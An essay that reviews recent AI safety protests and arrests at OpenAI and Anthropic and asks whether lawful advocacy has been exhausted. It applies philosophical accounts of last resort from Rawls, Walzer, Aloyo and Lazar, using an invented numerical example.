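# Have Lawful Channels for AI Safety Advocacy Been Exhausted?

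## What is the dispute about, and who is protesting?

Shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI chatbot Claude, began trading on 19 November 2026. More than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, and some of them blocked the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that at least four protesters were in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m., including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. A police lieutenant said the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free.

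Protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI systems that design or train more capable AI systems. They had Anthropic's own words to point to. In its paperwork for the share sale, Pho noted, the company had warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". (Securities law pushes companies to list risks in such documents, so the line is weaker as a confession than it sounds. But Anthropic also says on its website that RSI could come before most institutions are prepared for it, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).)

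Protesters who block doors tend to argue that lawful means have failed or won't work in time. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who spoke at the November rally, had made a version of this complaint at a Stop AI press conference earlier in the year, saying that the companies had put a gun to everyone's head and that the public was expected to "simply have to lie down and take it" (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Other campaigners with very similar fears disagree. Holly Elmore, who runs the lawful protest group PauseAI US, was on the way to a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress in April 2026, and described that work to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The dispute is therefore mostly within one movement, between people who agree that AI companies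 should stop but disagree about whether the law still offers a way to make them.

Blocking a company's doors to get a technology banned is normally civil disobedience, which means public, non-violent, conscientious law-breaking that aims to change a law or policy. Activists sometimes use the term more loosely. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024), for example, covers methods that often, but not always, include intentional violations of law. Blocking the doors is also disruptive protest, which obstructs an activity. Disruptive protest can be legal, as when a march with a permit obstructs traffic, but the argument over AI concerns the unlawful kind. A lawful channel is any legal way to influence AI development, such as legislation, elections, lobbying, litigation, petitions, permitted protest and appeals to companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose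 models at a given time and the work of building their successors.

Many theories of civil disobedience include a last-resort condition, which requires people to try lawful means before they break the law. Philosophers disagree about how much effort this requires.

### Arrests from 2024 to 2026

Before its protest at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, Stop AI announced that members would sit down in front of the entrance gate at noon on 21 October 2024. The organisers expected the police to arrest them. They planned to return to the gate after each release until a court kept them in custody, and then to plead necessity at trial. That defence excuses an offence if the defendant acted to prevent a greater harm and had no adequate lawful alternative, so the group intended from the start to have a court consider whether lawful alternatives existed.

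Protesters blockaded OpenAI again on 22 February 2025, and this blockade led to a trial. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's lead organisers, with misdemeanours that included trespassing, unlawful assembly and obstructing business operations. Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco and was in jail by August 2026, according to *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026). Reichstadter went back to jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

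On 10 August 2026, a different group of protesters, more than 30 student activists, occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised the protest. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, quotes a student organiser who worried about jobs, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech". The organiser did not mention extinction in that statement, but did claim that industry money has corrupted elections, so voting no longer works. This claim about lawful channels differs from Stop AI's.

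Police arrested protesters on both coasts on 19 November 2026. At Anthropic's headquarters, dozens of people had sat or stood in the doorway from around noon, and private security had failed to persuade them to leave, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). In New York, police arrested at least four people who rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq exchange's building in Times Square. The New York protest came from a group called Stop Funding Billionaires, which objected to workers' retirement savings being exposed to an AI bubble, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*. Protesters there were also angry about military and surveillance uses of AI. One of those arrested wanted a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout for the industry.

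The February 2025, August 2026 and November 2026 protests led to about two dozen arrests. The full count is higher, since police have arrested Stop AI members on other occasions. Only about seven of these two dozen arrests came from protests mainly about humans losing control of AI. The other protesters had complaints about money, work, water or war, and the lawful channels for those are partly different, such as securities regulation or local planning decisions on data centres. Someone who cites all these arrests as a sign that AI safety advocates have run out of lawful options is counting many people who were protesting about something else.

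### Stop AI and PauseAI

The two groups best known for protesting over frontier AI have similar names and a shared past. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The name came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that March. The institute, a non-profit, is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads the British group.

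Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner took part in PauseAI before launching Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law in protest, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman.

PauseAI has not relaxed its rule since. Under its *Protesters Code of Conduct*, everyone who joins a protest pledges non-violence and accepts responsibility for complying with all applicable laws. Protesters also promise to follow police instructions, as long as these do not conflict with their own rights or safety. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that decision-makers are already taking a stand for AI safety after hearing from its supporters, and that a pause is "entirely achievable" by democratic means. This directly contradicts the claim that lawful means have failed, although PauseAI has an obvious interest in making its own methods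 look good.

Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. In its written proposal, the group lists roadblocks and barricades at company entrances among its tactics, alongside "traditional protests", and promises to condemn anyone who turns violent. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes the group's website: "Non-violent resistance is the only answer." Members also take lawful action, such as joining the "Stop the AI Race" march in March 2026.

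The proposal gives two different accounts of how barricades would help. In the first, they publicise the cause. Stop AI cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns against governments, in which peaceful movements that engaged 3.5% of the population had a very high success rate, and hopes to reach that share in the United States. That would be about 12 million people, whereas about 20 members came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. The research is also about toppling tyrannical governments. Stop AI applies it to the US government by calling that government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, which few readers who aren't already convinced will accept. In the second account, barricades halt AI development directly, which a small group could do "very easily" by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres.

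The difference matters for the last-resort condition. If a blockade is a way of getting attention, the lawful alternatives are things like marches and advertising. If it is a way of physically preventing a catastrophe, the alternative is a lawful step that could prevent the same catastrophe in the same time, which is far harder to find. It is also harder to believe that four people blocking a door in San Francisco are preventing a catastrophe. Stop AI's best example is the British group Just Stop Oil, whose road and entrance blockades Stop AI credits with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain. The example is inconclusive because the Labour Party had promised that policy in its manifesto and then won an election.

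It is not clear who speaks for Stop AI today. Its press release for a July 2025 protest named three co-founders, Reichstadter, Kirchner and Derek Allen (Stop AI, 2025). In April 2026 the group said it had removed Reichstadter and Kirchner during 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to non-violence. But Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter as currently affiliated with the group when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, and people from Stop AI were demonstrating outside Anthropic on the day of Reichstadter's November arrest. "Stop AI activists" is a reasonable description of the people who block doors over AI risk, but the organisation may not have planned every blockade.

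Both groups have condemned threats and violence, most recently after the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

Law-breakers are a small minority among AI safety campaigners. In late 2025, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found that most groups avoided breaking the law and that several, including PauseAI, forbade it. ControlAI, a professional advocacy group, lobbies members of the British Parliament and does not hold demonstrations. Some protests are drastic but obstruct no one, such as the hunger strike outside Anthropic, which had reached its tenth day on 2 December 2026 (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

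### What the protesters want

The demands vary widely in scale. The mildest is that companies publish safety plans and keep to them. PauseAI UK got 63 politicians to sign an open letter criticising Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for failing to uphold its safety commitments (*One year of PauseAI UK*). Mandatory audits go further, because outsiders check a company's safety work without needing its consent. So does liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI does. Humans in Control (2026), a lawful grassroots group that hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election, counts responsibility for harm among its principles. Its much larger long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

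PauseAI wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its British group wants the halt to be global, with an international agency in charge. Protesters who marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's in July 2026 made the more modest request that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the elegance of this request.

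A ban on RSI would forbid a kind of research and could leave other AI development alone. Its scope would depend on the wording. KQED describes RSI as AI that autonomously designs and builds its own successor. Pho's broader description includes systems that "refine themselves", and a law written that way might forbid some of the help AI models already give researchers inside the labs.

Other campaigns want permanent or open-ended bans. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a campaign page tied to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Stop AI goes further and wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and never allow another. It would first limit training to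 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about what GPT-4 took, and then lower the limit to 10¹². A single modern AI chip can perform 10¹² operations in well under a second, so the lower limit would cover nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI acknowledges that this could damage infrastructure but considers that better than extinction.

A channel can work for one of these demands and be useless for another, mainly because different people have the power to grant them. A company can publish a safety plan within a week if an open letter embarrasses it enough, and a single state legislature can make publication compulsory. Audits and liability need a law and someone to enforce it, but one country can provide both. A pause is harder because a company or country that stops alone may lose ground to rivals, which is why the July marchers made their demand conditional. A superintelligence treaty needs agreement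 between governments that distrust each other, and no city council, court or chief executive can provide that.

Sterri and Skjelbred, two philosophers writing on whether to seek a ban on risky AI research or smaller reforms, point out that a ban needs enough support to pass and then a continuing willingness to enforce it. A campaign could win a single vote and still fall well short of that. They also raise an old worry among radicals that modest reforms improve things in the short run but drain energy from the larger cause. Someone who holds that view could see a new audit law as a setback.

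All this makes it easy to misunderstand one another about whether advocacy has failed. Stop AI's proposal includes a new federal agency whose staff must all believe that controlling superintelligent AI is impossible. If Congress never creates that agency, we learn very little about whether it would consider a request for audits. That might not even show that the channel is closed, because a working democracy also rejects proposals that most people don't want. Stop AI replies that the public is already on its side. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. The poll is evidence of a gap between public opinion and policy, but it is much weaker evidence of support for destroying every model since GPT-4, because respondents were answering a different question and gave up nothing by agreeing.

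Targeting Anthropic raises a similar problem, because the company could end its own work on RSI but cannot bind its competitors or sign a treaty. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI research non-profit Palisade Research, said in The San Francisco Focal's report on the November protest that the next step was for governments to intervene. When demands require government action, blocking a door in San Francisco can at most put pressure on the legislatures and governments that lawful campaigners are already trying to persuade.

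## Does last resort mean having tried everything?

The last-resort condition has at least three meanings, and a blockade can satisfy one but not another. Strict exhaustion allows people to break the law only after they have tried every lawful means and failed. The good-faith-attempt reading requires them to have made the normal appeals sincerely and to have reasonable grounds for thinking that more would be fruitless. On the reasonable-alternative reading, which depends less on what they have already tried, breaking the law is a last resort if no remaining lawful option offers a comparable chance of success with acceptable downsides.

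People who argue about blockades switch between these meanings, often without noticing. If a critic demands strict exhaustion and says "They never even filed a lawsuit," the reply "We have been writing to Congress for three years" is about good faith and doesn't answer the complaint.

### What Rawls wrote

The good-faith-attempt reading comes from section 57 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. The text, reproduced as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, discusses citizens who accept the constitution of a nearly just democracy that still commits some serious injustices. Such citizens have a duty to obey the law and a duty to oppose injustice, and sometimes can't do both. Rawls thought they could justify civil disobedience if the wrong was substantial and clear, normal politics had failed, and they had considered what would happen if every group with an equally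 good case did the same.

Rawls's passage on normal politics is one paragraph long, and its first half is misleading on its own. He begins by supposing that the protesters have made "the normal appeals to the political majority" in good faith and have failed. In the case he describes, the existing parties have been indifferent to the minority's claims or unwilling to accommodate them, legislators have ignored attempts to repeal the law, and legal demonstrations have had no success. A group that files one petition only so that it can later tell a judge about it has not appealed in good faith.

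Rawls then writes that since civil disobedience is a last resort, "we should be sure that it is necessary". But he does not require people to try every legal means first, adding that "it has not been said, however, that legal means have been exhausted." His reason is that people can always repeat a normal appeal, because free speech is always possible. No group could therefore meet a requirement to exhaust all lawful means before breaking the law.

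Rawls asks instead for a judgement about what past attempts have revealed. If those attempts have "shown the majority immovable or apathetic", protesters may reasonably think that further attempts would be fruitless, and they have met the last-resort condition. They can be mistaken about this as long as their judgement is reasonable, so frustration alone isn't enough.

An "immovable" majority has heard the case and refused, while an "apathetic" one may not have paid attention yet, in which case another year of publicity looks like the obvious lawful remedy. Stop AI says that most of the public already agrees with it. If so, the public isn't immovable, and the complaint must be that politicians ignore it. Rawls's wording can probably be read to cover this, since his examples of failure include indifferent political parties. But the campaign would then need evidence about parties and legislators,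 and a poll showing public support wouldn't provide it.

Rawls also treats the condition as only a presumption, since some cases may be so extreme that people have no duty to start with legal means. His example is a legislature that forbids the religion of a weak and defenceless minority. Nobody could expect its members to lobby for their own right to exist, and Rawls adds that even civil disobedience might be "much too mild" a response.

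I doubt that Rawls's exception, as written, covers someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, though they will be tempted to claim it.

The religious example is extreme because the majority, by passing such a law, has already shown open hostility, so appealing to its sense of justice is pointless. A Congress that is slow or sceptical about AI has not shown such hostility. An exception for enormous stakes and short deadlines might be defensible, and Rawls leaves room for one, but it would need a separate argument.

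Rawls comes closer to such an argument when discussing conscientious refusal, which means refusing an order directed at oneself. In such cases, the situation "may allow no time" to make a case to anyone, and a soldier need not obey an evil command while an appeal goes to a higher authority. This argument would support an engineer at an AI company who refused to do something monstrous, but it gives much less support to a protester blocking that engineer's door.

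The strict version is still easy to find in teaching materials. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 11: Rawls, "The Justification of Civil Disobedience"* (2012), a set of lecture notes on an essay with a similar argument, gives the condition as all other ordinary avenues having been "closed off". The lecturer then asks whether that is too strict, since there is always another avenue to explore, such as a new administration. This is a good objection to strict exhaustion, but the paragraph in *A Theory of Justice* already answers it.

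Two other parts of Rawls's theory could count against AI protesters before the question of last resort arises. Rawls would mostly reserve civil disobedience for violations of equal basic liberties and of fair equality of opportunity, because those violations are easy to see. He leaves disputes that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and a wealth of statistics to ordinary politics. He was thinking of economic policy, but whether frontier AI will escape human control looks like the same kind of dispute. Rawls also treats civil disobedience as a kind of public speech and distinguishes it from "militant action and obstruction". A blockade meant to attract attention can fit that description, but Stop AI's proposal also aims to halt AI development by physically keeping the staff out, which doesn't fit it well.

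(All of this assumes a nearly just society. Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating political authority*, argues that very few present-day societies qualify, which would leave most protesters outside Rawls's conditions altogether.)

### Why nobody can run out of lawful options

Philosophers of war have long argued about last resort. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist and probably the best-known living writer on just war, rejects a literal reading of it. He argues that such a reading would make war morally impossible, because "we can never reach lastness", or never know that we have reached it. Diplomats can always send one more note or hold one more meeting.

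Walzer rejected the literal test but did not support the Iraq war. In *So, is this a just war?*, Walzer (2003) called the idea of lastness an excuse for "postponing the use of force indefinitely", and accused France of using it that way. But Walzer also judged the American invasion unjust, arguing that inspections, an embargo and no-fly zones could have dealt with the threat Iraq posed in March 2003. This argument relies on a specific, less destructive alternative to the invasion and does not require showing that every conceivable alternative had been tried.

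Aloyo adds in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015) that even if the list of peaceful options were finite, some would be hopeless, and people would die while governments tried them. His example is sanctions on Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, which were unlikely to end the civil war by themselves in the short or medium term. A strict test would still have required governments to impose sanctions and wait before using force.

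A government might try to meet a strict exhaustion test by rushing through every alternative, opening talks in the morning and announcing sanctions that afternoon. Aloyo replies that most policies need time to work, so any sensible version of the test must give each of them a reasonable period. A campaigner could similarly email every legislator, launch a petition and file a lawsuit on Monday, then block a door on Tuesday. But once we require a reasonable amount of time for each attempt, we are judging its prospects rather than applying strict exhaustion.

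Aloyo also rejects milder versions of last resort. One permits war only when it is necessary for the just cause, but then a peaceful option with a tiny chance of success might be enough to forbid war. Another requires people to try only the peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of success. Aloyo objects with a hypothetical about the Rwandan genocide, in which negotiations have a reasonable chance of ending the killing but would take two weeks, while armed intervention would halve the deaths in that time. This version would still require the negotiations. Aloyo has more sympathy for a version that compares how much harm each option does, but thinks it only repeats the separate requirement of proportionality. Aloyo concludes that just war theory should drop last resort entirely.

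The case against strict exhaustion carries over from war to blocking doors, because it depends only on the facts that people can always act again and that acting takes time. The point about harmful peaceful options mostly doesn't carry over, because economic sanctions can kill large numbers of people and petitions don't, although delay might. Aloyo values non-violence only for the harm it avoids, whereas Rawls thinks that citizens of a nearly just society have a duty to obey the law even when breaking it would hurt nobody. Someone who agrees with Rawls therefore has a reason to keep the last-resort condition besides avoiding harm.

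### The case for a demanding test

Any minority that keeps losing can say that the majority will never change its mind. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures, a series at Scottish universities, gives the example of Americans who believe that abortion is murder. After voters have repeatedly refused to criminalise it, such a person may come to see firebombing a clinic as a justified last resort. Many minority positions in modern states have no chance of winning politically, so the speaker thinks the risk of violence never quite goes away.

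Some of the lecturer's examples in the MIT notes involve no firebombing and describe people who physically did what the protesters at Anthropic did. Members of Operation Rescue trespassed to block access to abortion clinics, and George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, blocked a school door to protest against racial integration. Wallace is an awkward example of civil disobedience, since governors usually have lawful channels. If sincere frustration with the majority is enough to excuse the AI protesters, it is hard to see why it would not also excuse Operation Rescue.

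Rawls recognized that if one minority may break the law, so may any other that has suffered an equal injustice for as long and has appealed as sincerely. If they all do so at once, the disorder could damage a constitution they each have reason to support, and the public may stop listening to any of them. Rawls adds that an injured minority is tempted to believe its own claims are as strong as anyone's, so it is often wise to act as though the other groups' claims were just as good. Jubb explains that this mattered so much to Rawls because civil disobedience is supposed to reassure people in a nearly just society that somebody will correct its injustices. It can't do that if groups resort to it whenever they lose a vote, because then nobody can count on anybody else to follow the rules.

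A few defeats are also weak evidence that a channel doesn't work. Suppose a bill has a one-in-five chance of passing in each annual session, independently of earlier years. It will fail three years running about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Campaigners who took three defeats as proof that the legislature was closed to them would often be giving up on a decent channel. Walzer makes the point without numbers in *Excusing Terror* (2001), an essay for The American Prospect. He calls politics "an art of repetition" and argues that campaigners learn by repeating themselves, and reach the last resort only after trying everything, "and not just once".

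Militants often say that they are too weak to do anything else. Walzer replies in the same essay that they may be mistaking an inability to mobilise the people they claim to represent for weakness against their enemy. A group that can't fill a hall may feel that politics is closed to it when it has not yet persuaded many people.

This is a strong case, but Walzer's essay supports it only imperfectly. The essay is about terrorism, which Walzer regards as indefensible however many alternatives someone has tried, and we can't apply his standard for murder unchanged to sitting in a doorway. Walzer also lists "nonviolent resistance, general strikes, mass demonstrations" among the options that terrorists pass over, so much peaceful law-breaking may be something to try *before* the last resort in his sense.

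Critics have also accused Walzer of a double standard. *Just us* (2005), a blog post on his two uses of "last resort", quotes the political theorist Corey Robin's complaint that Walzer refuses to accept the claim of last resort from militants but is ready to give it credence when governments make it. The blogger adds the example of a death squad in El Salvador in the early 1980s that has just murdered a trade union organiser, and asks whether the other organisers should learn by doing the same thing over and over again.

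The charge is partly unfair, since the 2001 essay applies the same scepticism to officials who say they have no choice but to bomb villages. But the example from El Salvador shows that repetition is good advice only where people have the time and can do it safely. American AI campaigners can do it safely, but whether they have the time depends on how soon they think dangerous systems will arrive, and people within the movement disagree about that.

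On balance, the last resort condition depends less on how many lawful means people have tried than on their evidence that the remaining ones would fail. People should look harder for alternatives the more harm they are about to do, and blocking a door for two hours does far less harm than murder. But the person who judges that lawful means are fruitless usually already wants to break the law, so it seems reasonable to ask for grounds that an outsider could check, such as the votes a bill received or the answers legislators gave.

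### Comparing chances and harms

The reasonable-alternative reading comes from the ethics of self-defence. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) describes last resort as a ban on wars whose benefits people could have achieved "by less destructive means such as diplomacy". Uniacke, another philosopher of war, argues that last resort has the same structure as the rule that defensive force must be necessary. In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a handbook chapter on just war, last resort means the least evil means of resistance. On all of these accounts, "last" no longer refers to order in a sequence.

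In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the philosopher Seth Lazar starts with the ordinary idea that harming an attacker is necessary if the defender can't avert the threat by doing less harm. On this view, someone who could save their own life by breaking the attacker's leg must not kill the attacker instead. Lazar then revises this idea in several ways.

One repair is to weight harm by who suffers it, which Lazar calls "morally weighted" harm. The defender must consider harm to everyone, including bystanders, but harm to a bystander counts for more than equal harm to the attacker. In a blockade, a passer-by's missed hospital appointment would count for more than a company's lost morning of work. It is less clear how to weight harm to the company's receptionist.

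The requirement can also be adjusted to account for what the defender knows. Suppose a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier and saved everyone, but the defender could not have known about it. Lazar says that shooting was still necessary in the relevant sense, because necessity should be judged from the standpoint of a reasonable person with the defender's evidence. By this standard, protesters are at fault if they never looked for lawful options, but not if they missed an obscure legal provision that no reasonable campaigner would have found.

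The biggest correction to the simple account is to consider each option's chance of success. Disarming the attacker might work half the time and break the attacker's rib, while shooting the attacker dead might work 90% of the time. The simple account requires the defender to choose disarming, since it could avert the threat with less harm. It would require this even if disarming worked only 10% of the time, which can't be right.

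Lazar compares defensive options in pairs, asking whether the extra harm of the more harmful one is justified by the extra reduction in risk. He rejects the simpler rule of ignoring any option whose chance of success is too low, because he finds that every such threshold gives silly answers near its edge. If defenders may always choose the most effective proportionate option, they may kill someone instead of breaking a rib to raise their chance of success from 85% to 90%. If they may choose only among options with "similar" chances, we have to say where similarity ends, and the same problem arises at that boundary.

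In one of Lazar's examples, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, and another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second option inflicts five extra units to avert four more, so one unit of harm serves no purpose. This makes the option unnecessary, even though it averts more harm.

We can write the reasonable-alternative reading in the same form. Let D be an act of disobedience and L any lawful option that does less harm, including doing nothing. Let p be the chance of securing the aim in time, h the morally weighted harm to other people, and V the moral weight of securing the aim. Then D is a last resort only if, for every such L:

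**V × [p(D) − p(L)] ≥ h(D) − h(L)**

The left side is what the protesters gain by breaking the law, and the right side is the extra harm they do. Lazar uses almost the same inequality in a footnote, but he treats the real comparison as a matter of judgement and warns that such precision is never available in practice. Burdens on the protesters themselves, such as fines and jail, are subtracted from the left side. Anyone who agrees with Rawls that breaking the law is wrong in itself can increase h(D) to account for that.

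Because L includes doing nothing, the test already covers proportionality. Aloyo wants to treat last resort as part of proportionality and drop it as a separate condition, while Lazar argues that an act that satisfies necessity will normally be proportionate. The choice of label matters little when deciding about a blockade, as long as someone compares the blockade with the lawful options.

### An example with invented numbers

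Suppose campaigners in an imaginary state want an independent safety audit of one company's next AI model before its release. They could send another petition, push for a state bill requiring audits, sue the company, or blockade its office. Getting the audit in time is worth 100 units. All the numbers in this example are made up and don't estimate how well these tactics work in practice.

| Option | Chance if release is two years away | Chance if release is three months away | Harm to others |
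|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated petition | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| State audit bill | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| Lawsuit | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Blockade | 5% | 5% | 3 |

Suppose that in the two-year case the campaigners have sent two petitions, held marches with permits, and seen the audit bill fail in two sessions while the leaders of both parties opposed it, but have never sued.

If last resort means having tried every lawful option, the blockade isn't a last resort, because the protesters haven't tried a lawsuit. Even if they sue and lose, it still won't be one, because they can send a third petition.

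The campaigners plausibly meet the last-resort condition under the good-faith-attempt reading. They have sincerely made the normal appeals, both parties have refused, and a reasonable person could judge another attempt fruitless after two defeats and with a 6% chance of success.

The blockade fails under the reasonable-alternative reading because the bill, though a poor option, has a slightly better chance of success and harms nobody. The blockade does beat the petition, adding four percentage points to the chance of success, worth 4 units, for 3 units of harm. It also beats the lawsuit and doing nothing. The main thing the good-faith-attempt reading can miss is that campaigners can be right that lawful means are nearly hopeless and still have no reason to think that blocking a door is more likely to work.

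Now suppose that release is three months away, the legislature isn't sitting, and the campaigners have only just heard about the model and haven't appealed to anyone. The blockade still fails strict exhaustion. It also fails the good-faith-attempt reading, unless this counts as one of Rawls's extreme cases. But it now passes the reasonable-alternative reading, because the bill can't become law in time and, compared with the petition, the best lawful option left, the blockade gains 4 units for 3 units of harm. The results under these last two readings have switched because the good-faith-attempt reading is mostly about what people have done, while the reasonable-alternative reading is about what they can still do.

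These results are fragile. If the blockade's chance in the three-month case is 3% instead of 5%, it does worse than even the petition. The same happens if we halve the audit's value to account for the possibility that the model isn't dangerous. Lazar similarly argues that in war, the less sure people are that a threat is real and unjustified, the harder it should be for them to justify doing harm to avert it.

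Stop AI believes the stakes are much higher. In the two-year case, the blockade would need a 9% chance of success to beat the bill. If the audit is worth 10,000 units instead of 100, the blockade needs only 6.03%, because the harm to people at the door barely affects the comparison. But a blockade with a 5% chance of success would still be worse than the bill, however high the stakes, because higher stakes raise the value of the bill as much as they raise the value of the blockade. So the possibility that everyone could die is a good reason not to worry much about inconveniencing office workers, but it doesn't show that blockades work better than bills.

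High stakes also make the test very sensitive to guesses. With 10,000 units at stake, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 10 units, more than three times the harm of the blockade. Nobody can estimate the effects of a protest that precisely. A protester who is slightly optimistic about blockades will find that they pass the test, which brings back the worry about people judging their own case.

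### Lobbying and blocking at the same time

So far the example has treated the options as alternatives, but a campaign can lobby and block doors in the same week. War offers many precedents for combining methods. Walzer points out that UN inspectors got back into Iraq only because of a credible American threat, so the threat of force supported a peaceful measure from the beginning. Aloyo suggests that armed intervention in Syria might have worked best together with negotiations. It makes little sense in either case to ask which method came last.

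When the options are compatible, the relevant comparison is between lobbying alone and lobbying plus a blockade. In the two-year case, lobbying alone has a 6% chance of success. If a blockade draws attention to the bill and raises that chance to 10%, it adds 4 units of expected benefit for 3 units of harm and passes the test. If it annoys legislators whose votes the bill needs and lowers the chance to 4%, it fails badly. A blockade that looked worse than the bill as a substitute could therefore be justified as a supplement, but even one that looked harmless could undermine the lawful work. The result depends on how legislators and voters react to disruption, which is an empirical question.

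Campaigns also have limited time and money, so doing more of one thing usually means doing less of another. Suppose the group has 500 volunteer hours left. Spending them on the blockade, including court dates afterwards, would raise the bill's chances by four percentage points. The lobbyists have already met every undecided legislator twice, so 500 more hours of lobbying would add only half a point. The blockade then gains 3.5 units more than lobbying would, for 3 units of harm, and it narrowly passes. But if the group has barely started lobbying, the same hours of lobbying might add two points, and the blockade would fail. The result depends on how much the next hour or dollar would achieve in each channel, which can be little in one that has worked well so far, or a lot in one that nobody has used properly.

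Under the good-faith-attempt reading, protesters have met the requirement by lobbying for years. When we compare uses of the next hour, those years are only evidence about whether more lobbying would achieve anything. They could be evidence for or against it, since a legislator who is already partly persuaded may need just one more meeting.

Time and money don't transfer perfectly between civil disobedience and lobbying. Someone willing to be arrested may be useless at lobbying, and a donor who pays for lobbyists may refuse to pay for bail.

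It also matters whether we count one protester's hours or a whole movement's. Lazar imagines three people, each facing an attacker. Each defender, acting alone, can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all the attackers without killing anyone. Each may be entitled to kill when judged individually, but the group is not. Similarly, a lone protester with a free afternoon can't pass an audit bill, but a movement with thousands of members perhaps could. Treating Stop AI and PauseAI as one group is a stretch, given that PauseAI's leaders expelled the people who wanted to break the law. But Lazar notes that even an individual can ask the others to coordinate. For a protester, that would mean finding out whether a lawful campaign could use their help that afternoon before deciding to block a doorway.

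## Must lawful efforts come first at all?

Every version of the last-resort condition gives lawful means some kind of priority, usually on the grounds that people have a duty to obey the law. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* derives this priority from a *pro tanto* duty to obey the law in a reasonably just, liberal society, meaning a duty that stronger reasons can outweigh. If people have that duty, they also have a *pro tanto* duty to use legal channels before illegal ones.

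A duty to obey the law gives only weak support to the claim that lawful efforts must come first. The duty is as good a reason not to trespass on Friday as on Monday, so sending letters in between doesn't make the trespass any more acceptable. It instead supports something like the reasonable-alternative reading, on which trying a lawful route matters mainly as a way to find out whether it would work.

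Many philosophers now also reject the premise that there is a general moral duty to obey the law. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, most recent writers on the subject begin by doubting it. The standard example is jaywalking across an empty street, which they think is not morally worse for being illegal. If they are right, the requirement to try lawful efforts first needs other support. The best candidates are fairness to fellow citizens who disagree, the risk that the protesters are mistaken, and the burden on people outside the dispute.

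### When the lawful option does more harm

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that lawful acts sometimes do more harm than violent ones. A legal strike by ambulance workers, for example, could easily have worse consequences than minor vandalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to question the emphasis on non-violence, but it is an equally good reason to question whether lawful means must come first. Suppose hospital staff want a minister to reopen talks about staffing. They could strike legally for a week or sit illegally in the ministry's lobby for an afternoon. If lawful means must come first, they would have to strike before trying the sit-in, even though the strike would harm patients.

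A defender of the rule can reply that it matters who decided on the burden. Patients who suffer in a lawful strike live under laws that they and their representatives can change, for example to require notice or emergency cover, or to ban strikes in some services. Visitors to the ministry have no comparable say over the sit-in. Raz also worried that civil disobedience, because it attracts attention, can lead others to break the law for whatever policies they favour.

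These are good reasons to give lawfulness some weight, and they could decide a close case, but they don't decide this one. A patient who dies waiting for an ambulance is not helped by the strike being legal, and critics dispute the empirical claim that disobedience spreads. If the strike and the lobby are the only two options, the staff should choose the lobby.

### Is there a right to disobey?

Raz denied that people have a right to civil disobedience in a state that adequately protects political participation.

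Raz's argument rests on his view that nobody needs a right to do the right thing, and that rights matter because they protect people from interference even when they act badly. A right to civil disobedience would therefore belong to every side of every dispute, however mistaken. An illiberal state denies some people part of their right to take part in politics, so those people may act as if the law recognised the missing part. A liberal state already protects the whole right by law, so people there have no missing part to claim by breaking the law.

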